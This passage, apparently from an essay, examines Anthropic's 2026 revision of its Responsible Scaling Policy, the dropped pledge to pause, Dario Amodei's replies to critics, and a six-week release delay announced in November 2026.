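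The new policy plainly limits Anthropic less than the old one did. It keeps the protections that Anthropic already had, which matters, but the company no longer promises to stop if future safeguards fall short. Anthropic will rarely be sure that it has a clear lead or that all its rivals are careful, so the two remaining conditions for delay may never apply. The text is also easy to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. These may have been improvements, but a limit that the company revises every few weeks does little to bind it.

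Anthropic lost the trust of some people who had relied on the pledge, but it also freed itself from an obligation that might have been ruinous. A confession that frees the confessor from a commitment deserves more suspicion than one that commits him to something, even if it is entirely true.

To its credit, the policy commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a better safeguard at a similar cost. Anthropic thereby accepts that a competitor might find one. But the policy's main argument depends on a contrast between "responsible developers", clearly including Anthropic, and others who would race ahead if it paused. The contrast may be accurate, but a company in the Pharisee's position would also draw it, and each of Anthropic's rivals could use the same argument about Anthropic.

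Anthropic's treatment of critics has been uneven. Hubinger was rude to a doubter who turned out to have a point. Later in 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, Dario Amodei answered him at length, which Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's answer included his own list of costly things the company had done, including delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was, so its record is relevant evidence, even though a list of one's sacrifices sounds like the Pharisee's prayer. The list would be a bad answer only if Amodei had used it to avoid discussing Calvin's particular complaints, and he did discuss them.

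The two readings of the policy are compatible. Anthropic was honest that it would not keep its promise, and it also removed a constraint. But this was not contrition in Niebuhr's sense. The pledge to stop had supported a larger claim, that the world could trust Anthropic to build dangerous technology, and the company still made that claim after giving up the pledge.

### A pause without a pledge

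Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described as a pause in general releases. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company had moved pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

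This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without binding itself in advance, since nothing in the February policy clearly required the delay. Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded, since HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company's newly listed shares were up 8 per cent. The company still lost time, but the delay may have given it a reputation for caution that has some value to shareholders.

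Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks is probably too short to settle that. A delay that continued while a competitor took Anthropic's customers would be a harder test.

Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model they considered too dangerous. Regulators outside the company would then judge the risk and enforce a real limit. The law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which answers the company's main objection to pausing alone. Williams and Freund had argued months earlier that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for such rules. Its record is mixed, because a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than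 no bill. Without the kind of law Amodei described, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training, and it has said it may wait longer if they are not.
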